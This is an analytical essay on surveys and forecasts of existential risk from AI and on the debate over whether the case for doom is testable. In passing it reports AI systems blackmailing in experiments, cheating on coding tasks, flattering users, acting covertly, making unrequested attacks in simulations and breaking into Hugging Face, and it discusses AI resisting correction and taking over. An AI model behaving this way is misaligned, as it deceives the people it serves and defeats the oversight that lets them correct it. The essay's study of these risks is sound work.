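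Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. In October 2023 it asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of 1,321 answers was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). AI Impacts repeated the question in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives a median of 10 percent and a mean of 18.3 percent for the repeated question.

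The newest figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which surveyed a panel of experts between 19 May and 10 June 2026. It asked about an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The experts answered once for a world where AI remains a capable assistant in 2030 and once for a world where it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work.

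| Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 2.1% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 5% |
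| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 10% |
| Experts, 2026, slow progress | AI kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 2% |
| Experts, 2026, rapid progress | AI kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 10% |

The researchers' median doubled between 2023 and 2024, but this exaggerates the change in their views. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, who worked on the 2023 survey, found that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents already gave at least a 10 percent chance, depending on the wording. In 2024 the share was 51 percent. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5 to 10 percent.

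A median also conceals how far apart the answers are. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania points out that a quarter of the 2024 respondents gave 1 percent or less and another quarter gave 25 percent or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything. (Mechanize, a company whose founders reject the case for doom, sponsored his post.)

The people who answer these surveys may be unrepresentative. Only about a tenth of the researchers AI Impacts invited in 2024 replied, and it thinks researchers at the leading companies were probably underrepresented. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may contain too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential. By contrast, the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk, asked a slightly different question before the event began, gave a median of about 50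 percent. The 2024 data are also old. In that survey, 34 percent of researchers favoured slower development and 34 percent faster, whereas Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half wanted to slow or stop frontier AI.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers AI Impacts' survey question, and the median answer was 10%. This is hardly independent evidence, since the models learned from text that people wrote, probably including reports of AI Impacts' surveys.

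### How the question changes the answer

The researchers' surveys combine extinction with disempowerment, so the answers don't show how likely respondents think extinction alone is. Their estimates for that may be much lower. For example, someone who expects a takeover with probability 10 percent, and accepts Greenblatt's 25 percent chance of extinction after one, should put extinction by that route at 2.5 percent. The 2026 panel was instead asked about a catastrophe, which would include an accident that killed a billion people even if no AI gained any power, but not a takeover that killed nobody.

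Extending the deadline can change an estimate even more. If progress is slow, the panel's median rises 25-fold, from 0.08 percent by 2030 to 2 percent by 2100. In a 2024 study by the same institute, a group of sceptics put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at about 0.1 percent, and a group of worried experts put it at about 20 percent. But for a broader set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave 30 percent and the worried experts gave 40 percent. Much of their disagreement was therefore about when AI would become so dangerous.

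Careless reporting can also change a forecast's deadline. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10 percent "within the next decade". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that such numbers are not based on data and only sound scientific, but she gives his deadline as 2030. The summary above the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives it as "this decade". If the danger were spread evenly over ten years, about 4 of Hubinger's 10 percentage points would fall before the end of 2030.

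Other well-known estimates are also hard to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists two alongside Hubinger's. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50 percent with no deadline. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70 percent within three years, but only if governments do not regulate AI and companies do not agree to slow down. According to Axios, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, gave 10 to 20 percent and added that anyone giving such a number is "just making a wild guess".

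None of these surveys asked how likely a takeover would be after a nuclear war or a collapse of civilisation. Ord's guess about great-power war comes closest, but it covers every kind of existential risk. If a war would mainly slow AI down, the panel's two scenarios offer a rough substitute. If rapid progress has a 50 percent chance, the average risk by 2100 is about 6 percent. If a war cut that chance to 10 percent, the average risk would fall to 2.8 percent. But this assumes that slow progress is as safe in a ruined and hostile world as in a peaceful one, and nobody asked the panel about that. Some forecasters also thought AI was becoming so involved in every other danger that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it.

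### Two opposite errors

Breaking a prediction into stages can make almost any outcome look unlikely. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican candidate for president. With even odds at each stage, Trump's chance was about 2 percent, but he won the nomination. Yudkowsky calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. A candidate who has survived five stages is stronger than he first appeared, so his odds at the sixth should be much better than even.

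The same thing can happen with AI. If a takeover requires ten steps and each has an 80 percent chance, the product is about 11 percent. But an AI that had completed the first five would have shown that it was very capable. If its chance at each remaining step were therefore 95 percent, the product would be about 25 percent. An AI might also be able to reach the same outcome without some of the steps.

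A vivid story can make an event seem more likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the next year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then suspend relations. The estimates for the invasion story were more than three times as high, even though an invasion was only one of the ways relations could have broken down.

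AI Impacts' 2023 survey may have produced a similar effect. The median estimate was 5 percent among researchers who answered the general question, and 10 percent among others who were asked specifically about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. A narrower outcome can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it. Rounding may explain some of the difference, since the means were closer, at 16.2 and 19.4 percent.

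About a third of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is a story about an AI named Sable. Such a story can help show that a takeover is possible, but each added detail makes that particular sequence less likely. A forecaster can check for errors by estimating the total risk first, then estimating the risk from each route separately and seeing whether the sum is close to the total.

### Does the case for doom make predictions?

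Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a more basic objection in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They argue that a theory about how training shapes an AI's motives should predict something about today's systems, and they think Yudkowsky and Soares's theory doesn't. They accept that Yudkowsky and Soares can't be expected to produce a hostile superintelligence as evidence. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have an interest in the answer.

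Yudkowsky and Soares offer examples of bad behaviour, such as blackmail in experiments, cheating on coding tasks and extreme flattery. Barnett and colleagues reply that people do all these things, so the examples fit "human drives" better than alien ones. They also object to treating an AI's friendliness as uninformative because training produced it, since by that reasoning a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone.

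They also reject the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can change only genes, which don't record what a person learns, while training adjusts every number in a model directly. They therefore expect training to work more like an upbringing, which usually gives people the values of their culture. This is a good reason to distrust the analogy with ice cream. But precise control over the numbers doesn't help developers who reward the wrong thing, or who can't tell which of two goals produced the good behaviour they rewarded.

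Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers must get alignment right before an AI is strong enough to kill everyone, because they won't be able to correct mistakes afterwards. Barnett and colleagues finally argue that developers could find and fix problems over a long period, as they have from GPT-1 to GPT-5. They expect AI systems during that period to be about as hard to control as Microsoft, which nobody can simply switch off but which can't take over the world either.

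On the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader replied that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, and that when it does appear in laboratory demonstrations, critics dismiss them as artificial. A logical argument about future systems can be sound without such evidence. Another reader thought the dispute about alien motives was a distraction, since a human with superhuman intelligence and selfish aims would be dangerous too. The second reply is stronger because, even if Barnett and colleagues are right that AI inherits human drives, many people with those drives have wanted power.

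Survival alone will not soon show which estimate is right. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the risk over the next decade is 10 percent and that it is 0.1 percent. If everyone is still alive after ten years, the chance that the higher figure was right falls only from 50 to about 47 percent. A forecast like Williams's is much easier to test. If it and a rival estimate of 0.1 percent started out equally likely, three years of survival without regulation or a slowdown would reduce the chance that Williams's forecast was right from 50 to 23 percent.

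A better test would use the two sides' conflicting predictions about what happens before any takeover. Barnett and colleagues would expect unauthorised behaviour to become rarer as developers correct each new model, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares would expect the corrections to fail once models gain new abilities and opportunities. The evidence so far is mixed. Training sharply reduced covert actions by OpenAI's o3, but GPT-6 Astra made unrequested attacks in simulations far more often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The Hugging Face break-in is consistent with both theories, since it resembles the cheating on tasks that Barnett and colleagues had named as one of the most plausible future risks.

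Optimists claim that developers can keep correcting AI even after it becomes able to resist them. That claim also needs testing, because it is a prediction about systems that don't yet exist.

### Have the prerequisites appeared?

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argues that the evidence already counts against the pessimists. He says that, as of November 2025, nobody had observed any of the three things their argument requires: sustained self-improvement by AI, autonomous strategic awareness, and lethal misalignment that resists correction. He thinks their argument distracts from job losses, surveillance and the power of a few companies.

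On self-improvement, he was right when he wrote and, on a strict reading, still is. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and also noted that AI could not yet improve itself recursively. Twenty of the researchers nevertheless considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic is some of the feedback that Good predicted, but people still direct the work, and a single acceleration doesn't show that the process can sustain itself. Hinton and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic helped write *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose title still treats the explosion as hypothetical.

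One of El Louadi's arguments was weak from the start. He observes that annual spending on AI research rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion while annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. But scores can't exceed 100 percent and the best models were already close to 90, so gains had to shrink however fast the models improved.

El Louadi's claim about strategic awareness has held up least well. The agents that attacked Hugging Face eight months later had no known plan beyond the test, but it is hard to say they had no strategy of their own. He gives no threshold for deciding whether a system has strategic awareness.

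Lethal and incorrigible misalignment has not appeared on the scale the argument requires, but its absence is weak evidence because people who observed it might not live to report it. El Louadi also says that measured rates of catastrophic failure had fallen by orders of magnitude every year. But the results for GPT-6 Astra show that at least one kind of dangerous behaviour can become more common in a newer model.

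### Which premises divide the two camps

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) uses language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between 2018 and 2026. The models broke each argument into premises, including unstated ones, and sorted them into current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. The paper then compares optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and looks for the "root" disagreements, the ones that would remain if the others were resolved.

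About 40 percent of these root disagreements concerned causes, 26 percent forecasts, 19 percent current facts and only 11 percent values. Causes and forecasts therefore made up about two thirds of the disagreements, although less than 40 percent of the premises concerned them.

The researchers illustrate this with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who considers the danger overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, the computer scientist behind the 99.99 percent estimate. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, with many well-behaved AI systems to counter any dangerous one. Yampolskiy expects systems to keep modifying themselves, and compares guaranteeing their safety forever to building a perpetual motion machine. The long history of inventing defences against new technologies does not reassure him, because he thinks people would not survive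 the failure they would need to learn from.

Podcast guests are not a representative sample, and language models did the sorting. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196 of them, but they did not check the later comparison of opposing arguments. The result does agree with the institute's 2024 study, in which sceptics and worried experts still disagreed after weeks of discussing their differences, mainly about how the world works.

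Koçak and colleagues hope that research can narrow disagreements about causes and that time will settle the forecasts. Their hope seems right for the speed of progress, which people can measure as it happens, but less so for whether humanity could recover from a serious failure. Small incidents provide some evidence, but people may learn little about an AI they cannot stop by studying one they stopped.
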